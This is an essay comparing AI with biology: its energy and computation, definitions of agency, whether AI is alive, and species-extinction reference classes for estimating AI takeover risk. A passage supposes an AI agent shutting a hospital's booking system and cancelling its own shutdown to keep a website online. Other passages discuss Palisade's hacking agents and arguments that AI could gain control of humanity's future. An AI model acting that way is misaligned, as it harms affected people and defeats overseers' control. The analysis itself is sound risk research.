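Yudkowsky had attacked the whole approach in 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the computation a task requires depends on the method, and that neither brains nor evolution use the methods AI developers use. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts.

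Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the funder, replied that he used the anchors to set a rough outer limit, not to pick a date. If existing methods would work given enough computation, then AI should arrive by the time people can afford that much, and better methods would only make it arrive sooner. Progress so far has come sooner than the anchors' median, which is compatible with his reply. But an outer limit that runs up to 10^41 operations leaves decades of uncertainty, and Yudkowsky was right that biology couldn't narrow it. Narrowing it required knowing how fast algorithms would improve, which Cotra had to estimate from the record of computer science.

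### The biosphere's power

Life as a whole still uses far more energy than AI. Hoehler and colleagues estimate that photosynthesis captures about 2,800 terawatts of sunlight (a terawatt is a trillion watts). All living things release about 280 terawatts by respiration, the process of getting energy from food. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 0.03 terawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The IEA says that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 0.055 terawatts.

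| System | Power in terawatts |
|---|---|
| Sunlight captured by photosynthesis | 2,800 |
| Respiration by all life | 280 |
| Human technology | about 14 |
| All human bodies, at 100 watts each | 0.8 |
| All human brains, at 20 watts each | 0.16 |
| All data centres, average for 2025 | 0.055 |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025, at full load | 0.03 |

Epoch AI's figure is a capacity and the IEA's is actual use, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the power of ordinary data centres. Both are also going out of date. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but its electricity use grew more slowly because newer chips do more with each watt. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 0.11 terawatts, which is still less than the world's brains use. The total power of AI chips would have to double 13 times to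 match the respiration of all life. That would take 13 years even if it doubled every year, as some forecasters expect an automated economy to do.

### The biosphere as a computer

Estimates of how much life computes differ far more than estimates of how much power it uses. In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) multiplied the number of cells of each main kind by the typical size of their genomes and got about 5 × 10^37 letters of DNA, enough to fill a billion shipping containers. Cells use DNA by copying stretches of it into RNA, at about 30 letters per second. If cells were copying all of it at once, life would be processing more than 10^39 letters per second. Nobody knows what share is being copied at any moment, so Landenmark and colleagues claim only that the rate is above 10^24 letters per second.

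Life doesn't release enough energy to support the higher figure. According to Kurian, the molecule that transcribes DNA uses about ten times kT per letter, or 4 × 10^−20 joules. At that rate, transcribing all DNA at once would take about 240,000 times the 280 terawatts that life releases by respiration.

*Life's Energy and Information* (2020) cites another estimate, 10^35 bits per second, based on the energy that photosynthesis supplies and the assumption that life computes using close to the minimum energy physically possible. This is an upper limit, since even ribosomes use 26 times the minimum and most of what organisms do, such as keeping warm, isn't computation.

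Kurian's own estimate is much higher and mixes evidence with conjecture. His group measured the light that certain protein fibres give off in solution and found signs that many molecules in a fibre were sharing a single particle of light and emitting it together, an effect called superradiance. He assumes that such fibres in living cells carry out logical operations, that each cell has 100 of them, and that each works at its top speed of 10^13 operations per second. That gives 10^41 operations per second for all complex life. Counting only animals' neurons would give 10^25.

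Kurian multiplies life's estimated rate of operations by the age of the Earth to get an upper limit of 10^60 operations in the history of life, although his inputs give about 7 × 10^58. He conjectures that the total is the square root of the roughly 10^120 operations that the observable universe could have performed. For comparison, he sets an upper limit of about 10^36 operations for computers in two years, which is a deliberate overestimate.

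The second step is the doubtful one, because light emission in a test tube doesn't show that cells compute with the light. Kurian also calculates that a brain working this way could give off up to 100,000 watts of heat while correcting errors. A real brain runs on 20 watts, so its fibres can't be working at anywhere near the rate that would produce that much heat.

At 0.03 terawatts, Epoch AI's figure, there would be enough power to run roughly 17 million H100s, if each chip draws 700 watts and a data centre draws 2.5 times as much power as its chips.

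| Estimate | Steps per second |
|---|---|
| 17 million H100 chips | 2 × 10^22 |
| DNA transcription, cautious figure | over 10^24 |
| All animals' neurons | 10^25 |
| Life's energy spent at the physical minimum | 10^35 |
| All DNA transcribed at once | over 10^39 |
| Kurian's protein fibres | 10^41 |

Life exceeds AI in every row, by a factor of between 50 and 5 × 10^18. The wide range mostly reflects disagreement about what counts as a step. The steps also differ greatly in kind. Trillions of bacteria transcribe the same genes over and over, and Landenmark and colleagues count every copy because each cell interacts with its own surroundings. That is reasonable for ecology, but no one can direct those cells to work together on a new problem the way an engineer can direct a thousand chips.

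### Kardashev scales

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the energy they control. A Type I civilisation commands the energy of a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps with a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Human technology scores about 0.7 and the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 about 0.45. Photosynthesis scores 0.94, so a planet covered in algae would outrank an industrial civilisation if mere use of energy were enough. Kardashev avoided this result by applying his scale only to civilisations, which means that somebody has to identify one before measuring its power.

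*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) keeps the Kardashev scale's numbered types but does not base them on energy. The levels run from fixed office automation at 0 to full AGI at 4, with superintelligence at 5. A system gets a score on each of ten properties, including planning, memory, tool use, physical skill and economic output, and its overall score is the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises weaknesses. The scale also measures how much capability a system gains per unit of resources it uses to improve itself, and whether it keeps its abilities when its surroundings change.

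These properties are much closer to what people want to know about AI than its wattage is. But measuring them requires choosing tasks and weights, a problem that a scale based on power avoids. Chojecki illustrates the levels with invented data, not tests of real systems. He also proves that a Level 3 agent will reach Level 5 if it improves itself fast enough, but the proof can't show that any real agent will.

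### What energy leaves out

Energy measures the size of a process or the resources it uses. Kempes and colleagues ask whether a species should be "proud or ashamed" of using a lot of power for its weight, and answer that it depends on what the species does with that power. A data centre uses similar amounts of electricity whether its chips are designing a vaccine or a weapon, or generating advertisements.

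Power is still useful for estimating how many copies of a model can run at once. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and the IEA tracks their construction by satellite, so electricity is a reasonable sign of where the largest AI projects are. It is a poor guide to how capable a system has to be before it is dangerous. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If that continued for three years, work that now needs a 300-megawatt site would need 300 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

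Harm doesn't depend on size in biology either. A blue whale uses far more energy than a mosquito, but mosquitoes kill hundreds of thousands of people a year by spreading malaria. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the virus uses no energy of its own until it enters a cell.

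## Agency: pursuing goals and keeping oneself alive

Two heaters can draw the same power, but only the one with a thermostat switches itself off when the room reaches 20°C. Whether that makes it an agent depends on the definition of agency, the capacity to act towards goals. These definitions fall into two groups.

Under behavioural definitions, a system is an agent if goals best explain what it does and it changes its actions when circumstances change. A dog that wants a ball behind a fence will try the gate, and if someone shuts the gate it will look for a gap. Knowing that the dog wants the ball lets us predict both moves, whereas someone describing its muscle movements would need a new description for each. These definitions apply regardless of what the system is made of or who gave it the goal.

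The biological definitions also require that the goals be the system's own and arise from its need to keep itself in existence. Jaeger (2023) gives one such definition in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. A cell makes the proteins and membranes that keep its own chemistry going, which biologists call autopoiesis, so staying alive is a goal that nobody assigned to it. According to Jaeger, a program always acts on behalf of some person or organisation.

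| System | Behavioural definitions | Biological definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely an agent: it has one goal and one way to reach it | Not an agent: people choose the temperature and make the parts |
| Bacterium | A simple agent: it changes direction when food runs low | An agent: it feeds and rebuilds itself |
| Dog | An agent with many goals and many ways to reach them | An agent |
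| AI agent of late 2026 | An agent: it works for hours towards a goal and tries another method when one fails | Not an agent: people set its tasks and keep its computers running |

Under the biological definition, a bacterium differs from an AI model in what it gains from reaching its goal, even if natural selection gave it that goal much as a developer gives a model its goal. A bacterium uses the sugar it finds to rebuild itself, while a coding agent gets nothing from fixing a bug. A dog that fetches a newspaper on command is also pursuing an assigned goal, but it has its own hunger and tiredness and may refuse. AI models refuse some requests too, though on Jaeger's account the refusal comes from their developers.

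### Degrees of agency

Regulators have to decide how closely to supervise each system, so they need more than a yes-or-no answer on whether it is an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, and they don't require an agent to have beliefs or desires like a person's. Autonomy is how far the system acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity depends on how many subgoals the system can balance and put in order, and generality depends on the range of its tasks.

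| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A single score would hide that the car is more autonomous than Claude but less general. The profile also describes a model together with its tools. An AI adviser that recommends share trades has much less efficacy than the same model with permission to make them.

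The efficacy score combines how much influence an agent has with the kind of environment it acts on. An agent with little influence gets 1 in a simulated world, 2 if it acts through people and 3 if it acts directly on the physical world. Each of the two higher levels of influence adds a point, and a system that only observes gets 0. By this rule a thermostat that controls a boiler scores 3, the same as Claude and more than ChatGPT-3.5, although ChatGPT was advising millions of people. This is a good reason to take scale into account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores only as a rough first guide and suggest adding scale, speed and whether the effects can be reversed.

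The goal-complexity scale also has little room left at the top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, already scored a 4, and a 5 requires a system to generate its own goals without limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest researchers could measure complexity by how long people need for the same tasks, as METR does, and METR has found rapid progress by that measure. But an agent could become far better at long tasks without moving up the scale.

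### What the observer has to choose

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that judging whether a system is an agent requires choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They say a choice is needed for each of four common conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal.

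The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which an observer can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. An observer of a language model must likewise choose whether to count its tools as part of the system. The model alone turns text into more text, but a system that includes the tools can also delete files and send money.

To find the source of an action, an observer has to decide which causes to include. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. When a self-driving taxi brakes, the source might be its software, the engineers who wrote the software or the pedestrian who stepped into the road.

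Goals are even harder to identify, because any behaviour fits some goal. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C has the goal of doing so. Mathematically, any behaviour is consistent with a goal that values all outcomes equally.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A vending machine gives crisps for one button and chocolate for another, so its output changes with its input, but the rule connecting them stays the same. Similarly, a language model whose parameters are fixed after training responds differently to different conversations but always applies the same enormous rule.

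There can be good reasons for these choices, although Abel and colleagues call them arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and a pedestrian has good reason to measure a lorry's speed relative to the road rather than to the lorry itself. Abel and colleagues mention one way to choose, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to treat a system as having goals when doing so is useful. By that standard, a coding agent is an agent. Someone who knows that it has to make a program pass its tests can predict that it will look for a substitute if a piece of software is missing, without examining billions of parameters. The rock isn't an agent, because assuming that it wants to reach the bottom adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity.

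### New uses for an engine block

The biological family includes a bolder claim about what AI can do. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman give the example of an engine block, which can drive a car but can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine bottle holder or something to crack a coconut on. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, or deduce that it will open a coconut from knowing that it makes a good paperweight.

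Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can only deduce things from the categories and rules it starts with. It can combine them in a vast number of ways, as a child can combine Lego bricks, but it can't cut the bricks up and tape them together in ways the rules never allowed for. A robot that bumped into the engine block might record that it was hard and sharp, but would have no reason to look for those properties. If opening the coconut took several steps, the robot would also have no sign that it was getting closer. Organisms can find new uses because they have needs, so some things matter to them and others don't. Roli and colleagues conclude that some behaviour of organisms is beyond any algorithm, and that AI built from algorithms can never reach general intelligence.

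Roli and colleagues take one of their examples from mathematics. Andrew Wiles described his work on Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling around a series of dark rooms and finding the light switch in each. They consider each switch an insight, and they hold that no algorithm could produce one.

AI has since done mathematics of this kind, including refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, using models that are programs running on ordinary computers. Either a program can have such an insight or a famous problem can be solved without one. In both cases, mathematics no longer supports the claim that algorithms face a barrier here.

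Breaking into a computer is closer to the engine block example, because the intruder uses part of a program for something its designers never intended. Claude Opus 4.6 usually succeeded in Palisade's trials, but that is weak evidence, because the flaws were deliberate and the model's training data may have described similar ones. The coconut example would now be a poor test, because it has been online since 2022.

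The argument goes wrong because a fixed set of starting elements doesn't rule out much. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible strings of 100 characters, and some of them describe uses for an engine block that nobody has thought of yet. The difficulty is finding the few good strings, and a model trained on human writing has a far better guide than a robot moving at random.

The evidence better supports what Roli and colleagues say about present weaknesses. Models did poorly at RoboQuest's household searches and at designing new tests of AI for METR, both of which require working out what is relevant. But these results measure current performance and don't prove that better models will fail too.

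Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's output depends entirely on its input, and not on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on the forum post *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model has gigabytes of such history in the parameters it learned during training. The commenter is right about history but doesn't address the point about needs. A model's parameters don't feed it or repair its computer, and proving theorems doesn't give it a reason to care about theorems.

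### Autonomy first

Some biologists allow that a machine might meet their definition of intelligence. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) define intelligence as achieving a fixed goal by variable means, a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James. One of their examples is a flatworm in water containing barium, which destroys its head. The worm grows a new head that can tolerate barium, changing the activity of only a handful of its tens of thousands of genes.

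One paper draws five principles from living things and puts autonomy first. The others are growth from active parts, continual rebuilding, use of physical constraints, and constant signalling between parts. An organism has to look after itself from the beginning, and its more advanced abilities develop from that. AI developers usually build the abilities first and try to add autonomy later.

Current systems have partial versions of some of these principles. Programs can choose what they learn from, or practise against copies of themselves, but most of their learning is still passive and none of it serves to keep the system in existence. Modular robots can join together, but they do not make their own modules. Some models keep learning after their initial training, but engineers normally decide their structure and what counts as success. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that training is becoming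 more autonomous.

One proposal is to measure autonomy by degrees, alongside flexibility and the ability to take on new kinds of problems. Experimenters would disturb a system, see whether it still reached its goal, and find out where the goal came from. This is more useful than Jaeger's definition, which draws a sharp line between agents and everything else. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives to its charger when its battery runs low does a little to keep itself going, and one that could also order and fit its own spare parts would do more. Jaeger's definition counts neither as an agent, so an inspector who relied on it would miss the increase in autonomy.

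### Is AI alive?

If agency requires a living thing's needs, it matters whether AI is alive. Haseltine (2026), a former Harvard professor and founder of several biotechnology companies, says in *A New Form Of Life* that it is. He defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment, and he finds all four in AI. He counts viruses as living even though they do nothing until they enter a cell. He responds to the objection that AI depends on people for hardware and electricity by saying that all life depends on something, and that people would die without an atmosphere or a food chain. The astrobiologist Sara Walker, in *AI Is Life*, also regards technology as life and not as an artificial replacement for it.

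The other side defines life by metabolism, the chemistry with which an organism turns food into its own working parts. Frank, in *Why organisms are more than machines*, traces this view to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who saw a living thing as a pattern that persists while matter and energy flow through it. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, classify AI as a non-living artefact because it doesn't produce and maintain itself in this way.

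A data centre is the hardest case for them. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (Korecki and Carissimo, 2026) compares its walls to a cell membrane and its cooling, which keeps the temperature between 18 and 27°C, to an animal's control of its body heat. Worn-out parts are replaced, as old cells are. Korecki and Carissimo call this "a kind of metabolism", but they concede that a data centre has no desires and can't yet reproduce without people.

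Unlike a living thing, a data centre doesn't repair itself. If the staff left but the electricity stayed on, it would lose one server after another, because its energy goes into calculating and cooling and none into making new parts, whereas a bacterium with plenty of food would go on rebuilding itself. Haseltine is right that something can need an environment and still be alive, but needing people to make repairs is a different kind of dependence. Self-sufficient AI, with its own robots and factories, would no longer need people for this.

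Both definitions give awkward results. A mule is clearly alive but can't reproduce. A chain letter reproduces, varies and undergoes selection, using the energy of the people who copy it, so Haseltine's four properties are too broad. Another popular definition requires life to be "self-sustaining". IAI's *Life doesn't have to be biological* describes the problem this creates for RNA molecules in the laboratory, which evolve only because an experimenter keeps moving samples from one test tube to the next. AI models depend on people in much the same way.

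The two sides mostly agree about what a data centre does, so their dispute won't help predict what an AI agent will do. It matters more for the separate question of consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

### Harm without a will to live

A thing can fail the biological test and still do enormous harm. The smallpox virus did, with no metabolism and no interest in anything.

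An AI agent could do harm by competently pursuing a goal that someone gave it. Palisade's agents broke into computers because researchers told them to, and a criminal could give the same instruction. Even an instruction that sounds harmless could lead to harm. If a company told an agent to keep its website online all weekend and gave it control of the servers, the agent might free capacity by shutting down a hospital's booking system on the same servers. It might also cancel its own scheduled shutdown because an agent that is off can't look after the website, and it could do this without any wish to live.

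Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions are more useful than the biological test for estimating this kind of risk. Efficacy roughly indicates how much damage an agent could do, and autonomy indicates how likely it is that a person would be there to stop it. Complex goals make it harder to check whether the agent is doing what its owner meant. Jaeger wants the debate to be about the dangers of today's "narrow" AI instead of the arrival of true artificial agents. But "narrow" is a poor description of a model that writes software, proves theorems and breaks into computers, and those abilities are dangerous whether or not the model is called narrow.

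The lack of drives does remove one route to conflict. An animal can't decide to stop needing food, so two hungry animals may fight over one carcass even if neither is aggressive. An AI agent that has finished its task needs nothing more, and its owner can give it a different goal without overcoming hunger or fear of death. Roli and colleagues add that an AI able to choose its own goals would not be aligned with human interests and might be uncontrollable. If so, people should worry more about a system that passes the biological test than about one that fails it.

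How much safety this provides depends on the task. A task such as "keep profits growing" never ends, so an agent that pursues it always has a use for more money and computers, and a reason to stay switched on. A habit of self-protection could also develop without any developer intending it, either through training or through the selection for selfish traits that Hendrycks expects from competition.

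Engineers could also restore the missing drives on purpose. Pezzulo and Levin recommend building machines that maintain themselves and set their own goals. They point out that having parts with their own goals carries a risk for organisms. In cancer, cells stop cooperating with the body and go back to surviving and multiplying for themselves. They say that "robot cancer" isn't a problem yet, because engineers give the parts of a machine very little autonomy, but that this could change.

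## What the fate of other species is taken to show about AI risk

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but people decide how much forest gorillas keep, whether anyone may hunt them and which of them live in zoos. Many writers on AI fear that an AI more capable than people could one day have the same power over humanity. They use other species as the reference class for what might happen to humanity.

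### The gorilla argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison well known in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control the fate of gorillas.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger.
3. AI may come to surpass humans in the same respect.
4. So the fate of humans may come to depend on AI.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, called this the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

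A system can be more intelligent than people without seeking or gaining power over them, so the comparison with gorillas leaves a gap in the argument. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, fills it with a longer version, the "second species" argument. Unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, Ngo sees a significant chance that they will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that those goals will conflict with ours, and that the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. The reasons Ngo gives for these steps in the conclusion do not depend on the comparison with gorillas. They are that many training environments reward the pursuit of goals, that human wishes are complicated, and that developers have poor tools for shaping what an AI pursues.

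In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) calls the species comparison the most succinct argument for AI risk, though "very far from airtight".

### Turning extinctions into percentages

Bostrom's argument doesn't include an estimate of how likely its conclusion is. Freitas-Groff made the most explicit attempt to estimate this from the record of other species. About half of all megafauna species, usually defined as animals over about 45 kilograms, died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, shortly after humans arrived. If humans facing superhuman AI are like a randomly chosen megafauna species facing human hunters, their chance of extinction is about 50%.

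But humans may be exceptional. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other great ape has driven a species extinct, although apes too are more intelligent than most of the animals around them. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, so the average is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. Across the roughly 450 primate species, the average is 0.11%. He repeats the calculation for other groups of victims, and for genera (groups of closely related species), of which there are four living among great apes and 72 among primates.

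| Victims | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| All mammal species, projected for the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The loss of the megafauna species can therefore support a chance of either one in two or one in 900. The one-in-900 figure is hard to defend for AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, because most primates are monkeys and lemurs that never came close to dominating their surroundings. The great apes are a more reasonable check, because AI could think somewhat better than people and still gain no decisive advantage, just as chimpanzees gained none over monkeys.

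Freitas-Groff also includes mammals introduced to islands by people, because AI might likewise bring abilities that are new to its surroundings. Each introduced predator species raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points. On an island with 100 bird species, five introduced predator species would wipe out about three bird species on average. Introduced plant-eaters had no effect in these data.

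The contrast between predators and plant-eaters is more useful than the percentage. Cats and goats can both be new to an island, but only cats hunt birds. An AI's goals may matter as much as its capability, and we can't infer those goals from bird extinctions.

Gorillas, which gave the argument its name, count as survivors in these figures because they are still alive. Bostrom's conclusion is about control, and Freitas-Groff's other measure, the share of available resources that a newcomer takes, is closer to that. That share depends heavily on what counts as a resource. Humans use about half of all land, which is 15% of the Earth's surface. Together with the species they have domesticated, they make up 4% of the weight of all animals but only 0.016% of the weight of all living things. Freitas-Groff also uses the 69% average fall in wildlife populations since 1970, though a falling population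 doesn't show that humans took the resources the animals had been using.

### Two averages, far apart

The species class gives a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524% for the chance of human extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI. The detailed section on species gives 8.24% and 0.907% for the same period, and Freitas-Groff doesn't explain the difference. In both versions, the arithmetic mean is about ten times the geometric mean.

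An arithmetic mean adds the estimates, so the largest ones dominate. A geometric mean multiplies them, so a single tiny estimate can pull it down a long way. Freitas-Groff applies the geometric mean to odds, which for a probability p are p/(1 − p):

average odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

He then turns the average odds back into a probability. A zero would make the product zero, so he replaces zeros with the next-lowest estimate. The table shows the results of both methods, with equal weights, for the three figures for megafauna species, and then the results when the smallest figure is made ten times smaller.

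| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 6.25%, 0.11% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| 50%, 6.25%, 0.011% | 18.8% | 1.9% |

The change halves the geometric mean and hardly affects the arithmetic one. Removing the 50% instead would reduce the arithmetic mean to 3.2%.

The arithmetic mean seems the better choice because the estimates are rival answers to the question of what AI's arrival resembles. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it resembles the arrival of humans gets a 5% risk from that possibility alone. Learning that lemurs are harmless doesn't reduce that 5% unless it also makes the human comparison less likely. A geometric mean is better for combining several rough measurements of one quantity, where a guess ten times too high should cancel a guess ten times too low.

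The gap is even wider for the measure of resources, with an arithmetic mean of 5.99% over 50 years and a geometric mean of 0.0141%. The lowest estimate behind these averages is below one in ten billion, but the smallest share Freitas-Groff lists, 0.016%, is about one in three million after he divides it by 450. The lower figure may be a spreadsheet error, which would distort the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean.

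### Technologies, asteroids and governments

Freitas-Groff's other reference classes give very different answers. These are his arithmetic means for the first 50 years.

| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources AI would control |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.69% | 6.0% |
| Earlier technologies | 3.94% | 13.7% |
| Defective products | 2.29% | Not estimated |
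| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | Not estimated |
| States and companies | Not estimated | 20% |

The figure for extinction from earlier technologies comes mostly from an assumption. Freitas-Groff counts inventions that people at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None of them did, so he needs a formula that gives a chance above zero after a run of harmless cases:

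p = 1 / (2n + 2)

where n is the number of such inventions. Nine harmless ones give a 5% chance that the next will kill everyone, and no inventions at all would give 50%. He expects this estimate to be too high. The 13.7% in the last column is also a different kind of number from the rest, because it is the chance that a major invention transforms the world and not a share of anything.

A reference class of known threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons, gives a risk estimate about 1,200 times lower than the species class does. Freitas-Groff thinks this is too low for AI, because an AI that wanted people dead might look for survivors, unlike an asteroid.

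He gives states and companies as examples of agents that are already more capable than any individual. Governments in the United States spend the equivalent of 44% of national output, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. Few people fear that these organisations will wipe them out, which suggests that a powerful agent can control a great deal without killing the people around it. But states and companies are made up of people and depend on their work, which may not be true of advanced AI.

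Averaged over all the classes, his estimate of the risk of extinction within 50 years is 3.75% by the arithmetic method and 0.03% by the geometric one. He gives the species class the most weight, known extinction threats the next most and the others far less. Someone who gave known threats such as asteroids more weight than the species class would get a much lower estimate from the same data.

### Choices behind the species figure

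The calculation treats humanity as a typical victim, but there are eight billion people, they live on every continent, and they can recognise a threat and organise against it. This makes them more like rats, which humans have failed to exterminate despite centuries of trying, than like mammoths. However, people could not survive in such numbers without farms, power stations and transport, which an enemy could attack.

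Africa kept more of its large animals than Australia or the Americas did, perhaps because African animals had evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them. If that is the reason, gradual progress in AI capability may be safer for people than sudden progress.

Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, would be a closer match for us than the megafauna, since they competed with our ancestors for the same food and land. They are all gone, but researchers still disagree about how much our ancestors contributed to their disappearance. Some groups also interbred with our ancestors, and many living people carry Neanderthal DNA, so "extinct" is not quite the right word for them.

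Human hunters did their damage over thousands of years, so a forecaster also has to decide how much of it AI could match in 50. Freitas-Groff combines two answers: almost none if AI moves at the pace of a biological species, and all of it if its pace depends on how much computation it performs. He puts the chance of enough computation for the full effect in the first ten years at 22% to 25%, and his average risk estimate for that period is 1.64%. Computation tends to overstate AI's speed, because an AI that could plan a war in a second would still have to wait for factories to build the weapons.

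### Plants, microbes and the oxygen disaster

Freitas-Groff counts only animals because he considers them more similar to AI, better researched and easier to understand. The last two reasons are reasonable for a rough exercise but don't make animals the right class.

Adding plants would greatly reduce the average. Botanists have named nearly 400,000 plant species, and if none of them had driven any megafauna extinct, dividing the human figure of 50% among them all would give about one in 800,000. Adding bacteria would reduce it much further. These additions would lower the average only by adding harmless species to the class, so they would not lower the risk from AI.

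Including microbes in the reference class would also add one of the worst disasters in the history of life. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive, and it may have destroyed the methane that kept the planet warm. Freitas-Groff mentions cyanobacteria in a single sentence, as a possible cause of Snowball Earth, a period when ice covered most or all of the planet. His other example is burrowing worms, which may have wiped out many of the soft-bodied creatures that lived before them.

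He leaves both out of the calculation. That would be consistent if the class contained only intelligent newcomers. But he includes invasive mammals because they suddenly bring new abilities to a place, and cyanobacteria did that on a far larger scale. Their effect is hard to express as a percentage because microbes leave few fossils, and nobody knows what share of species died.

Cyanobacteria had no brains, so they count against the idea that only intelligence gives a newcomer power over everything else. But they don't make AI look safer, because the oxygen they released was a waste product, and an automated economy could likewise harm people through its heat, pollution or land use without any AI intending it.

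### Chimpanzees never ruled the mice

Humans don't control the fate of every animal. Oxford Martin School (2014) announced Bostrom's book with the more careful claim that the fate of "many animal species" depends more on humans than on the animals themselves. We can decide what happens to gorillas, but mosquitoes and cockroaches live among us even where we don't want them. This limits the first premise without refuting it, because an AI that couldn't control cockroaches might still control humans.

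In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues against the second premise, that intelligence explains human control. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, also questions the comparison by looking beyond chimpanzees. Freitas-Groff expresses Carlsmith's point numerically by dividing by eight, which counts the apes that never gained control as well as the one that did.

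A defender can reply that intelligence brings control only beyond some threshold. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, can write down what they learn, build traps from one another's designs and plan a campaign against mice that lasts for generations. The reply is plausible, but it changes the argument. If a threshold explains human power, AI might have to pass another one to dominate us, and nobody knows whether another exists or where it would be.

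### Culture, language and who inherits them

Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that human power comes from two things no other animal has. One is symbolic language, which lets people describe planets, atoms and the distant past. The other is technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and a human brain achieves little on its own. Carlsmith adds that a human with no education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

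Vinding calls these advances "zero-to-one" differences because they can happen only once. Once a species has developed physics, for example, it can only improve its physics. He therefore expects AI to add to human knowledge without leaving us as ignorant as chimpanzees. This argument challenges the second premise, that human power comes from intelligence, and the third, that AI can surpass us in the same respect.

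History supports much of this. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years without building a city or a steam engine. But hunters with spears, fire and spoken language were apparently enough to kill off the megafauna, so a newcomer can be deadly with only a small part of the knowledge and technology humans now have.

Vinding uses chess to argue that the best humans are already close to the limit in some skills. In the Elo rating system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A beginner starts at about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2882, and a perfect player might reach 3600. On these figures, the gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and a perfect player.

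The remaining gap is still very large in practice, because at those ratings the champion would score fewer than two points in 100 games against the perfect player. Being near the top of a scale wouldn't help people much in a conflict if their opponent nearly always won. Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible result, while nobody has shown that science or military strategy has a ceiling close to human ability.

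Vinding has a stronger case when he claims that people could understand advanced AI far better than chimpanzees understand people. He quotes Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to grasp anything abstract. We have theories of computing, economics and evolution that apply to minds unlike our own. But people could understand an AI and still be unable to stop it, just as a programmer who knows exactly how a chess program works can still lose to it every time.

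AI doesn't have to build a culture of its own, because it learns from ours. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* treats this as a reason to expect continuity, since new machines join an existing system of people and tools. It quotes Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses its own chips to design better ones. Intel's growth still slowed as the company got larger. If a million AI programmers appeared tomorrow, progress would soon depend on the supply of chips and energy.

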